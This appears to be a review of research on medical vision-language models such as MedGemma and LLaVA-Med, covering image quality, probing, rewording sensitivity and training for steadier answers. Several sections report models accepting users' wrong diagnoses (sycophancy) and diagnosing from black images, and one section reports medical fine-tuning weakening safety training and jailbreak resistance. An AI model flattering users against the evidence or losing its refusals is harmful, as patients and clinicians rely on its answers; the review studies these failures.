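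MedGemma flagged 78.0% of the unreadable retinal photographs, more than any other model, although it had lost the most accuracy on the merely imperfect ones. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 82.5% of brain MRI scans with severe movement, while GPT-4o flagged 23.0%. The prompt mattered a great deal. The newer version of Claude flagged 62.9% of one set of damaged MRI scans when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to choose a category.

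Medical training doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement of image quality either. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) tested 23 models on this skill and found that several medical models did worse than general-purpose ones.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly won't reliably reveal that a scan is poor. Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. Every model's confidence was higher than its accuracy, and the gap grew as the images got worse because the models kept giving consistent answers while more of those answers were wrong.

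In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) degraded images in steps by adding noise or blur, then replaced them with a black rectangle at the last step. They included only questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently with the clean image. At each step they asked every question twice, once with an "I don't know" option and once without. The results below are from the version with that option.

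The breaking point for each set of images was the first step at which the share of correct, confident answers was no higher than a model could get by always giving the most common answer. The table shows how often MedGemma still gave an answer at that point, and how it responded to a black image.

| Images | Still answered, noise | Still answered, blur | Response to a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
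| Retinal photographs | 64.8% | 16.0% | Declined all 256 questions |
| Skin lesions | 100% | 100% | Gave the same diagnosis for all 346 |
| Radiology questions (VQA-RAD) | 84.4% | 86.7% | Answered 113 of 128 |

An image at the breaking point isn't necessarily unreadable. Under noise, 67.2% of MedGemma's answers to the radiology questions were still correct at that point, so some useful detail may have remained. A black image contains no useful detail, but MedGemma diagnosed a skin lesion from it every time.

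In the radiology set, 37 of MedGemma's 128 answers stayed correct at every step from the clear scan to the black image under noise, and 32 did so under blur. The correct answer was "no" in 34 of the 37 and 28 of the 32, so MedGemma may have defaulted to "no" once the image was unreadable. An ordinary robustness test would still count all of these as perfect results.

The study can't show whether medical training causes this behaviour. Hao and Floresca also tried LLaVA-Med and Ovis, a general-purpose model, but neither gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images. LLaVA-Med usually chose the same option letter whatever the image showed. Ovis declined every question about the clean retinal photographs and nearly every radiology question. Declining this often would be safe when an image is black, but it makes the model useless for good images.

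Whether MedGemma chose "I don't know" for the retinal photographs also depended on where that option appeared in the list. MedGemma chose it for every black image when it was last, but never chose it when it was first or in the middle.

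## Why medical training can leave a model fragile

An irrelevant change, such as a different order of options, can alter a medical model's answer. There are four plausible explanations, and several can be true at once. The model may fail to express knowledge it has, it may answer from the text alone, medical training may have weakened its ability to follow instructions, or something inside it may respond to the style of a question. But an explanation accounts for the effect of medical training only if the medical model has the problem more severely than its general-purpose counterpart, and many of the relevant experiments didn't check whether it does.

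### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model may give a wrong diagnosis because nothing inside it distinguishes sick patients' scans from healthy ones. It may also make the distinction internally and lose it while producing the answer. A linear probe helps to tell these cases apart. Each layer of the model turns the image and question into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers leave the model unchanged and train a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from those numbers:

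$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here h is the hidden state, W and b are the numbers the classifier learns, and p̂ gives the probability of each answer. The classifier can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in h, so if it does well, the hidden state must contain the answer in an easily readable form. If probes were no more accurate than the models' own answers, that would count against the idea that hidden states contain correct answers that the models don't give.

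*MedProb* applied this method to 14 matched pairs, using questions from PathVQA (pathology), SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology). The researchers trained a probe for every layer on up to 1,000 labelled questions from each set, then used the layer whose probe did best on separate questions. Most questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

Gemma 3 4B averaged 57.05% when prompted and 79.47% when probed. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 69.00% and 81.98%, so the gap between them shrank from about 12 points with prompting to 2.5 with probing. On these questions, size seems to affect a model's prompted answers more than the information that probing can recover from it.

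The next table shows how much more accurately the probe read answers from each medical model than from its general-purpose counterpart. The last column shows how many of the three question sets appear in the medical model's training data.

| General-purpose model | Medical model | Difference (points) | Sets in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | MediX-R1 2B | +11.31 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | MediX-R1 30B | +3.72 | 3 |
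| InternVL3 1B | BioMed-InternVL3 1B | +2.36 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | MedVLThinker 3B | +2.16 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | MedVLThinker 32B | +1.65 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MedVLThinker 7B | +1.15 | 0 |
| LLaVA 7B | LLaVA-Med 7B | +0.17 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | BioMed-Qwen2-VL 2B | +0.05 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | MedMO 8B | −0.19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | −0.95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | MedMO 4B | −1.65 | 3 |
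| OpenFlamingo 9B | Med-Flamingo 9B | −1.93 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | BioMed-Llama 3.2 11B | −2.30 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | −4.92 | 2 |

The medical model did better in eight pairs and worse in six. The average difference is 0.8 points, but about zero without MediX-R1 2B. Most of the differences are too small to support firm conclusions, because the test sets had only 263 to 500 questions each. MedVLThinker 7B is 1.15 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL 7B in the table, but its best layer is 0.9 points behind in the study's layer-by-layer analysis.

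The researchers suggest that MediX-R1 improved because it was trained with reinforcement learning, but MedVLThinker was too, and it improved only slightly. MediX-R1 was also trained on questions from all three sets, which may have helped, although MedMO was also trained on questions from all three and did not improve.

MedGemma 4B answered more accurately than Gemma 3 4B when prompted, but the probe read answers from it less accurately. In this pair, medical training seems to have improved how the model expressed its knowledge without adding to it. If medical training mainly stopped a model from expressing its knowledge, MedGemma should have done worse when prompted and better with the probe.

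The probe learns from labelled examples, while the prompted model gets none, so the probe could just be learning which kinds of question usually have the answer "yes". To check this, the researchers trained new probes for two general-purpose models, using either black images or images that belonged to other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and question set | Prompted, real image | Probed, real image | Probed, black image | Probed, wrong image |
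|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, SLAKE | 69.9 | 82.4 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, SLAKE | 76.6 | 84.1 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6 | 75.3 | 68.4 | 69.1 |

On VQA-RAD, a probe given only black images was about as accurate as the models were with real images. Patterns in the questions therefore explain much of the probe's success. Real images still raised the probe's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, so the hidden states do contain visual information. The researchers don't report this check for PathVQA, where probing raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy the most, from 57.0% to 86.4%.

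They also trained two models on the labelled questions before prompting them, to make the comparison fairer. The probe still led by 84.7% to 79.5% on SLAKE and by 70.3% to 59.5% on VQA-RAD, but its lead on PathVQA disappeared. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge therefore probably came from training on the questions.

Probing was also less sensitive than prompting to the order of the options. Moving the correct answer from first to last changed InternVL3 1B's accuracy by 10.5 points with prompting and 2.1 points with probing.

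### Diagnosis from descriptions, and what the encoder separates

McLaughlin and colleagues looked for unexpressed knowledge in a different way. They asked each model to describe an image in detail for a physician, then had GPT-5.1 diagnose the image from the description alone. Gemma's F1 rose from 54 to 65 for pneumonia and from 42 to 65 for melanoma. The researchers interpret this as partial recovery of knowledge that direct questions had suppressed.

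That interpretation is doubtful. Gemma's original scores were low because it often refused to answer, whereas GPT-5.1 never refused. On the melanoma questions Gemma answered directly, its F1 was 71, and always answering yes would score 67. MedGemma's F1 for melanoma rose from 60 to 67, but its share of correct answers fell from 58% to 55%, so the descriptions mainly made the model diagnose melanoma more often. For breast cancer, the results stayed close to guessing. The method can also miss knowledge that a probe would detect, because a description contains only what the model can put into words.

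The researchers then tested whether the image encoder's output separates diseased images from healthy ones. They used the silhouette score, which for each image is:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here, a is the average distance to other images with the same diagnosis, and b is the average distance to images with the opposite diagnosis. A score near 1 means the two groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average was 0.10 for brain tumours and 0.026 for chest X-rays, which fits the models' greater difficulty with pneumonia.

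A low score doesn't prove that the encoder missed the disease. X-rays also differ in body size, angle and exposure, and these differences can outweigh a small but consistent sign of illness. Even the brain tumour score is low, although MedGemma diagnosed 79% of those images correctly.

LLaVA-Med's encoder did not consistently separate the diseases better than LLaVA's, which is unsurprising because Microsoft left the encoder unchanged when it built the original LLaVA-Med.

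### Answering from the text

If a model does not use the scan, its answer depends only on the text, so rewording the question may change the answer. This explanation would be wrong if models did badly without images. It would also not explain how medical training could leave a model fragile if medical models relied on images more than their general-purpose counterparts did.

Models can do very well on questions about images without seeing the images. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a text-only model came top on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. The researchers built it from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, released before ReXVQA, so the original model is unlikely to have memorised the questions. The wording of the questions and options must give away many of the answers. A medical model that trains on similar questions could learn to use these clues instead of learning to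 read X-rays.

*MIRAGE* also tested leading models on six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was higher for the medical ones. It exaggerates how much a model can work out from the text, because correct guesses count towards it. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and 50% by guessing without them would have a ratio of 67%.

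Merely mentioning a scan can also change a model's answers. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 general-purpose models written records of 1,772 people and asked which of them had depression (701 did). The researchers then added a phrase saying that the records included MRI data, without providing any. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the two small models that changed most.

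| Added to the written record | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| Mention of MRI data | 72.8 | 48.0 |
| Mention, MRI measurements and MRI image | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Mention, MRI measurements and unrelated image | 72.8 | 67.5 |
| False mention of a different type of brain scan | 70.2 | 36.1 |
| Remark about the weather | 5.6 | 3.1 |

The phrase alone produced the entire gain for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Replacing the patient's scan with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog, made almost no difference to either model.

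The phrase raised Qwen2.5-VL 3B's accuracy from 63.7% to 81.6%, and the share of people with depression it correctly identified rose from 8% to 62%. But the probability it gave to depression rose for healthy people too. The written records apparently already contained useful evidence, and the phrase made the model more likely to give a positive diagnosis. A hospital that added real scans and saw the same improvement could easily attribute it to the scans.

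The larger models generally changed less. In a second group of patients, some of whom had cognitive decline, the phrase made several models worse. InternVL3.5 14B's F1 fell from 77.3 to 58.4.

Vu and Balloccu also tested MedGemma. Adding the phrase raised the 27-billion-parameter model's F1 for depression from 46.7 to 58.2. For cognitive decline, both sizes of MedGemma gave identical outputs with and without the phrase. These results don't suggest that medical training consistently causes or prevents the effect.

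Some evidence links changes of answer to how a model uses the image. In 200 chest X-ray cases, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of MedGemma's attention fell on the abnormality that radiologists had marked. That share was 41% lower in cases where rewording the question changed the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, and the finding is a correlation.

Lingshu relied on the X-ray far more than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model it came from, so reliance on text doesn't explain what medical training does in general. It better explains particular models, such as the pathology model SlideChat.

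### Forgetting how to follow instructions

Training on new data can overwrite what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the medical training examples are mostly captions or yes/no questions, the model may get worse at handling other requests. Evidence that models still follow instructions as well after such training would count against this explanation.

Some of the loss happens before any medical training. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all the language models it tested, including those trained on LLaVA's data, became worse at following instructions after they were fine-tuned, mostly on questions about images. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) found that training on images also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 and Mistral on most language tasks, with especially large drops in school mathematics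 and science. Restoring the original language weights made the models much worse with images.

Medical training can make a model worse at following instructions. In *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026), this ability fell sharply after researchers trained a model to give consistent responses to a wide range of instructions. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch with the model's original training, in which the format of the answer depended on the instruction.

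Training a model on one medical specialty can also make it less accurate in another. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) trained a Qwen model on eye images, then on pathology questions, and tested it on the eye images again. The model lost 5% of its accuracy even with the paper's method, which was designed to limit forgetting, though the paper reports that this loss was smaller than with standard LoRA.

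*InfiMed-Foundation* (2025) mixed general instructions into its medical training to preserve the model's other abilities, much as Google did with MedGemma. LLaVA-Med's final training stage had no such mixture, which may partly explain its sycophancy.

### Losing safety training

Medical fine-tuning can also undo some of a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) reports that this happens in medical vision-language models and that they become particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks that combine images and text.

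More detailed figures come from text-only models. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3 8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3 32B from 6.40 to 4.85. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, while UltraMedical, a medical model built from it, did so 61.2% of the time. Another medical version of the same Llama model reached only 4.8%, so the damage depends heavily on how developers train the model.

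The effect of medical training may also depend on the test. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data isn't medical. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions had this effect. One reason is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, so fine-tuning can easily disrupt it.

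### What shuffled answers reveal about MedGemma

MedGemma is sensitive to the format of a question even without images. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter version 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. Adding three worked examples lowered it to 35.7%, and the model then chose option A 76% of the time, although A was correct for only 32% of the questions. Worked examples are meant to show a model what kind of answer to give, so this result fits the idea that MedGemma has lost some general skill.

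The researchers also changed the order of the four answer options, which on average changed 59.1% of the answers.

| Change to the options | Accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| All moved by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| All moved by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Only wrong options swapped | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The 59.1% figure is probably too high. In a separate experiment with 1,000 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan put the answer options in four orders and matched each answer back to its original option. MedGemma's accuracy averaged 45.1% across the four orders, which is close to its normal level and hard to reconcile with the 20–27% in the table.

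A scoring error could explain the difference. If the software marked answers using the original positions of the correct options, a model that always chose the same option, wherever it appeared, would score about 25% after a random shuffle and 17% after a move by one place. Swapping only the wrong options would not change its accuracy. The published results are close to this pattern. Order still matters, though, because agreement across the four orders in the separate experiment averaged only 70%.

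MedGemma's accuracy also rose, from 47.6% to 51.8%, when the researchers scored the option letter to which it gave the highest probability instead of its written answer. This suggests that some knowledge reflected in the model's probabilities is lost in its written answers.

These results don't show that medical training caused the problem, because the study didn't test Gemma 3. Comparisons of models before and after training do show forgetting, but the clearest evidence of lost safety comes from text-only models, and the size of the loss varies greatly. Forgetting is therefore a risk of medical training that developers can reduce, and it probably explains more about LLaVA-Med than about MedGemma.

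### An internal feature that responds to phrasing

MedGemma tends to answer differently when a question sounds formal. To find out why, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into simpler parts. Each hidden state in MedGemma 4B contains 2,560 numbers, and any one of them may contribute to many different concepts. The autoencoder approximates the hidden state as a sum of features:

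$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, f<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature i, and d<sub>i</sub> is the pattern of numbers that this feature adds. The autoencoder has 16,384 features but is trained to use very few at a time, about 77 for each token. Ideally, each feature then stands for something recognisable.

In the 17th of MedGemma's 34 layers, feature 3818 responded strongly to formal questions. Its strength was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". For questions containing the word "evidence", its strength was 342 when the question was formal and 68 when it was casual, so it wasn't simply detecting that word. MedGemma was more likely to answer no when the feature was active.

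A feature that accompanies a change of answer need not cause it. The researchers tested this on 158 chest X-ray questions for which rewording had reversed MedGemma's answer. For each one, they measured how much feature 3818 had changed between the two wordings, and subtracted that change from the hidden state for the reworded question:

$$x_{patched} = x_{reworded} - (f_{reworded} - f_{original})\,d$$

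They then let the model finish its answer. If the feature played no part, this patching should have had no effect.

The effect of patching was measured by the answer margin, which is the model's raw score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, patching reversed 44.8% of the change in margin caused by the rewording. It restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases, or 15%. This percentage is lower because a partial recovery often isn't enough to change the answer. For example, if rewording moves the margin from +2 to −2, recovering 45% of the difference brings it back only to −0.2, and the answer is still "no".

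The same procedure hardly changed the margin on 158 questions that MedGemma had answered consistently. Feature 3818 therefore seems to cause some reversals, but not most. In 43 of the 158 cases, patching recovered less than a quarter of the margin.

The idea that formal wording makes the model cautious doesn't explain every reversal either. In 64 of them, the answer changed from no to yes. One of these happened when "Does this show atelectasis?" was reworded as the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", which should have made a yes less likely if the idea were right.

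The researchers say MedGemma 4B is based on Gemma 2, but it is based on Gemma 3. The confusion may come from the name of the autoencoder, gemma-scope-2-4b-it, where the 2 refers to the second version of Google's Gemma Scope tools.

Google trained that autoencoder on a general-purpose Gemma model. It can still pick out a meaningful feature in MedGemma, which suggests that medical training left much of this layer's structure intact and that Gemma 3 may have the same feature. Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't run the patching test on Gemma 3, so their result shows one way that wording changes MedGemma's answers, but not whether medical training made the model more sensitive to wording.

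## Training aimed at steadiness

Developers can train a medical model to keep its answer when someone rewords a question or suggests a wrong diagnosis. In published experiments, this training usually reduced the failure it targeted. But some of the trained models became less accurate on unfamiliar data, and others gave steadier answers partly because they relied less on the scan.

### Training MedGemma on reworded questions

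Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR. The two questions in each pair were about the same X-ray and had the same meaning but different wording. They applied LoRA to layers 15 to 19 of the language model, which meant training about 0.1% of the model's parameters, and left the image encoder unchanged. They chose these layers because the feature that responds to formal phrasing is in layer 17.

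At first they trained the model only to give matching answers to both wordings. It learned to answer "yes" to every question, which is perfectly consistent, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added a term for accuracy to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p\,\|\,q) + D(q\,\|\,p)\right] - \lambda\left[\log p(y) + \log q(y)\right]$$

Here p and q are the model's yes/no probabilities for the two wordings, y is the correct answer, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weight λ was 1. If the model gives "yes" a 90% probability for both wordings, the first term is zero whatever the X-ray shows. The second term is about 0.2 if the correct answer is yes and 4.6 if it is no, so always answering "yes" no longer minimises the loss.

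Of 158 test questions, the number with a flip fell from 23 to 7, and the number answered correctly fell from 133 to 130. *PSF-Med* reports a larger test, which also includes a version with LoRA in all 34 layers. The table gives percentages, with flips measured as the share of rewordings that changed the answer.

| Version of MedGemma-4B | MIMIC-CXR, accuracy | MIMIC-CXR, flips | PadChest, accuracy | PadChest, flips | VinDr-CXR, accuracy | VinDr-CXR, flips |
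|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3 | 6.7 | 59.0 | 13.1 | 57.2 | 12.7 |
| Five layers trained | 89.9 | 4.2 | 82.1 | 7.5 | 74.7 | 8.5 |
| All layers trained | 84.3 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 10.3 | 53.5 | 5.8 |

Training five layers improved both measures on all three collections, although the training X-rays came only from MIMIC-CXR. Training all the layers reduced flips further on two of the collections but lowered accuracy on PadChest by 19 points. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that this version memorised patterns in the text.

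In a separate comparison, training layers 0 to 10 reduced the differences between the model's scores for the two wordings by 86%, more than training the middle layers, 15 to 19 (80%), or layers 25 to 33 (63%). All three choices eliminated flips on the 355 validation questions. The researchers don't report training with the accuracy term alone, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary training on chest X-ray questions.

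### Steadier answers, but less use of the X-ray

The rise in PadChest accuracy from 59.0% to 82.1% is the most impressive result in the table, but probably the least reliable. On 250 PadChest questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, training the same five layers raised accuracy only from 66.4% to 69.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

*Consistent but Dangerous* helps explain the difference. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested both trained versions with and without the X-ray. They also ran this test on LLaVA-Rad before and after similar training. The table gives percentages, and the columns for all unchanged answers come from adding up their published counts.

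| Model | MIMIC-CXR, steady and unchanged without image | MIMIC-CXR, all unchanged without image | PadChest, all unchanged without image | PadChest, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 25.5 | 55.1 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| Five layers trained | 58.2 | 65.3 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| All layers trained | 78.6 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 65.4 | 79.5 | 99.3 | 82.6 |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained | 56.4 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 61.7 |

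The researchers emphasise the first column, where the share more than doubles after training five layers. Much of that increase comes from MedGemma answers that already stayed the same without the image but flipped when the question was reworded. Once training stopped the flips, those answers moved into the first column. The second column is a better measure of lost image reliance. It rose by only 10 points (10 of 98 answers) with five layers trained, but by 25 points with all layers trained.

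On PadChest, the original model's accuracy almost equals the share of its answers that stayed the same when the X-ray was removed, and the same is true after training five layers. The questions are yes/no, so a wrong answer that changes without the X-ray must become right. The published counts therefore imply that the original MedGemma would have scored about 98% on these 861 questions without any X-rays, compared with 42.3% with them. Nearly every answer must be predictable from the question's wording, and training raised accuracy because the X-rays changed fewer answers. The X-rays in this set may have been badly rendered, in which case relying on them less would raise test accuracy but harm patients.

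The larger PadChest set in *PSF-Med* may have less of this problem. Still, a hospital shouldn't take the 82.1% as evidence that the trained model reads unfamiliar X-rays better.

The same kind of training evidently had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad, another medical model. Its answers came to depend more on the image, but on PadChest its flip rate rose from 1.5% to 25.4% and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

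Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without an image. However, a model that answers "no" by default would get no reward for correctly reading a normal scan, because its answer would be the same with or without the image.

### Suppressing one feature while the model runs

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan also reduced flips without changing MedGemma's weights, by removing the contribution of the feature linked to formal phrasing every time the model ran. They compared this with rewriting each question into a standard form, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" All figures are percentages for MIMIC-CXR.

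| Method | Flips | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Feature suppressed | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Question standardised | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 |
| Both | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 |

Suppressing the feature cut flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Suppressing a different feature of similar strength had almost no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the layer in general. On PadChest, flips fell by 20%, from 42.4% to 33.8%. The starting rates are much higher than in the table of trained versions, mainly because this experiment counted a question as a flip if any rewording changed the answer, whereas that table counts each rewording separately. Training five layers cut flips by more, 37% on MIMIC-CXR and 43% on PadChest, although the difference in counting makes the relative reductions only roughly comparable.

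One advantage of suppression over training is that the model's answers depended slightly more on the image afterwards. Suppression also adds only about 2% to the running time. But it requires access to the model's internal states, which hospitals don't have for commercial models.

Standardising the question should have worked better than it did, because a model that always picks its most likely answer can't give different answers to two wordings that have been converted to the same sentence. The software recognised only 14 findings and their synonyms, and it probably often missed or misidentified the finding in one of the two wordings. A form with fixed questions would avoid this problem without changing the model.

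### Teaching a model to check a suggestion against the image

Xue and colleagues tried to correct a different failure, in which a model accepts a user's wrong suggestion. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B with LoRA on four collections, covering skin, eye, chest CT and chest X-ray images, and compared three kinds of training:

- Plain training used the question and the correct answer, with no suggestion from a user.
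- Training with suggestions added a user's opinion to each question but kept the correct answer as the target.
- Training with reasoning also taught the model to write an explanation before answering.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the image, the question, the user's suggestion and the correct answer. It had to describe what the user claimed and what the image showed, then explain any conflict between them. The researchers balanced right and wrong suggestions so that the model being trained wouldn't learn to accept or reject all of them.

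They then tested the models on new images from the same four collections and on five unfamiliar collections. Each wrong suggestion came with a supporting argument. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Familiar, no suggestion | Familiar, wrong suggestion | Unfamiliar, no suggestion | Unfamiliar, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.62 | 44.75 | 72.07 | 52.01 |
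| Plain | 99.56 | 91.18 | 64.33 | 44.05 |
| With suggestions | 80.11 | 76.28 | 66.43 | 50.75 |
| With reasoning | 90.55 | 91.25 | 81.83 | 63.84 |

(The paper's text gives 68.31% for the last figure, but 63.84% is the average of the five published results.)

Plain training doubled the model's accuracy under wrong suggestions on familiar collections, even though the training included no examples of rejecting one. The model had learned those collections almost perfectly, and high confidence in an answer presumably makes a wrong suggestion less likely to change it. On unfamiliar collections, the model became less accurate with or without a suggestion. A hospital that tested it only on images like those in its training would get a very misleading result.

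Training with reasoning gave the best results on unfamiliar collections, mostly because it made the model more accurate overall. Accuracy rose by about 10 points without a suggestion and 12 points with a wrong one, so the drop caused by a wrong suggestion shrank only from 20.1 to 18.0 points. One collection, BioMediTech, accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain under wrong suggestions. On another, HuSHeM, accuracy fell slightly.

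It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning to weigh the image against the suggestion. MedGemma may have learned broader skills in describing images from GPT-4o's explanations. The prompt for this version also included a warning that clinicians' opinions "might be inaccurate", and the researchers don't report how the original MedGemma responds to the same warning.

Prompts alone can make a large difference. In EchoBench, Yuan and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate from 59.15% to 33.72% and Grok-2-Vision's from 89.95% to 58.93%, without lowering accuracy on neutral questions. Xu and colleagues developed a prompt that tells a model to filter out social pressure and return to the image, but models given this prompt resisted the pressure only 40.6% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that prompting was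 not enough.

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far, from Neuro-VL, a newer medical model trained on nearly a million MRI and CT studies. Its training included examples of correcting a user's false assumption. The researchers tested it on 246 brain MRI studies that showed either a glioma (a type of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), first suggesting the correct diagnosis and then a wrong one. Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%.

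GPT-5.4's 99.6% is weak evidence that it reads scans well, because it could reach that score by agreeing with the user. Normal scans are a better test. When the question wrongly assumed an abnormality and named its location, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing one in 51.4% of cases, down from 87.7% with a neutral question. Neuro-VL stayed at about 96–97%. This shows that a medical model can resist false assumptions very well, but the correction examples may explain only part of the result, because Neuro-VL also had far more brain scans to learn from.

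### LoRA and faulty images

In MedFM-Robust, Cui and colleagues reached a conclusion about image faults that is nearly the opposite of what the five-layer version of MedGemma might suggest, that LoRA is a safe way to make a model steadier. They tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D to outline structures such as tumours and polyps. These aren't vision-language models, because they don't produce text. The score is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect outline scores 1.

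Image faults lowered the score by 0.048 on average after LoRA and by 0.025 after full fine-tuning. Most of that gap came from SAM-Med2D, which lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning under general faults such as blur and noise. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning under the same faults. LoRA also gave lower scores on clean images, so full fine-tuning was the better choice in this test.

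MedGemma had also been tuned with LoRA when its score for drawing boxes around findings fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on faulty ones. MedGemma 1.5, tuned the same way, fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. Cui and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning on this task, so the drops can't be attributed to LoRA. The scoring may also exaggerate them, because a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the reference is at least 0.5, and a shift from 0.52 to 0.48 turns a success into a failure. General-purpose models, which had no training for the task, scored only 0–10% even on clean images, so they offer no useful comparison.

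Other evidence contradicts a general rule that LoRA makes models fragile. *MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, 2026) tuned three general-purpose image encoders to classify images from 12 medical collections, then tested them on images with random faults. The table gives average accuracy on clean images in percent and the accuracy drop in points.

| Encoder | LoRA, clean | LoRA, drop | Full fine-tuning, clean | Full fine-tuning, drop |
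|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.04 | 6.19 | 82.75 | 7.72 |
| DINO | 88.14 | 6.14 | 84.84 | 7.12 |
| DINOv3 | 88.97 | 5.02 | 86.50 | 4.52 |

LoRA lost less accuracy with two of the three encoders and was still more accurate than full fine-tuning on faulty images with all three.

These results are compatible with those in *PSF-Med* because LoRA only determines which parameters training can change, while the examples and the loss determine what the model learns. Sadanandan and Behzadan adapted the language model, then trained and tested it on reworded questions. For the box-drawing task, Cui and colleagues adapted the image encoder, trained it to produce coordinates and tested it on faulty images. Their training did not encourage the model to give the same box for a clear scan and a noisy one. Sadanandan and Behzadan's training would probably not help MedGemma with a noisy scan either.

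### The same approach in general-purpose models

Training Gemma 3 and MedGemma on the same 500 question pairs would show whether medical knowledge makes this kind of training more effective. No one seems to have published that comparison, and no independent group appears to have repeated the MedGemma experiment. The closest work trains general-purpose models to rely more on medical images.

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with LoRA and a two-part reward. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer changed when the researchers swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. They compared the result, which they called CORAL, with the original model and with a version that other developers had trained on medical image questions using a reward for accuracy alone.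 The test had 400 questions, and the table gives percentages.

| Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Same answer after scrambling the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.5 | 34.5 | 51.8 |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 58.8 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 50.8 | 69.8 |

CORAL was the most accurate with the image, but its answers were the least likely to change when the researchers cut the image into squares and shuffled them. Training raised its accuracy by about 7 points with the image and 16 points without it, so it seems to have improved the model's guesses from the text at least as much as its reading of images. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that some test questions came from collections used in training.

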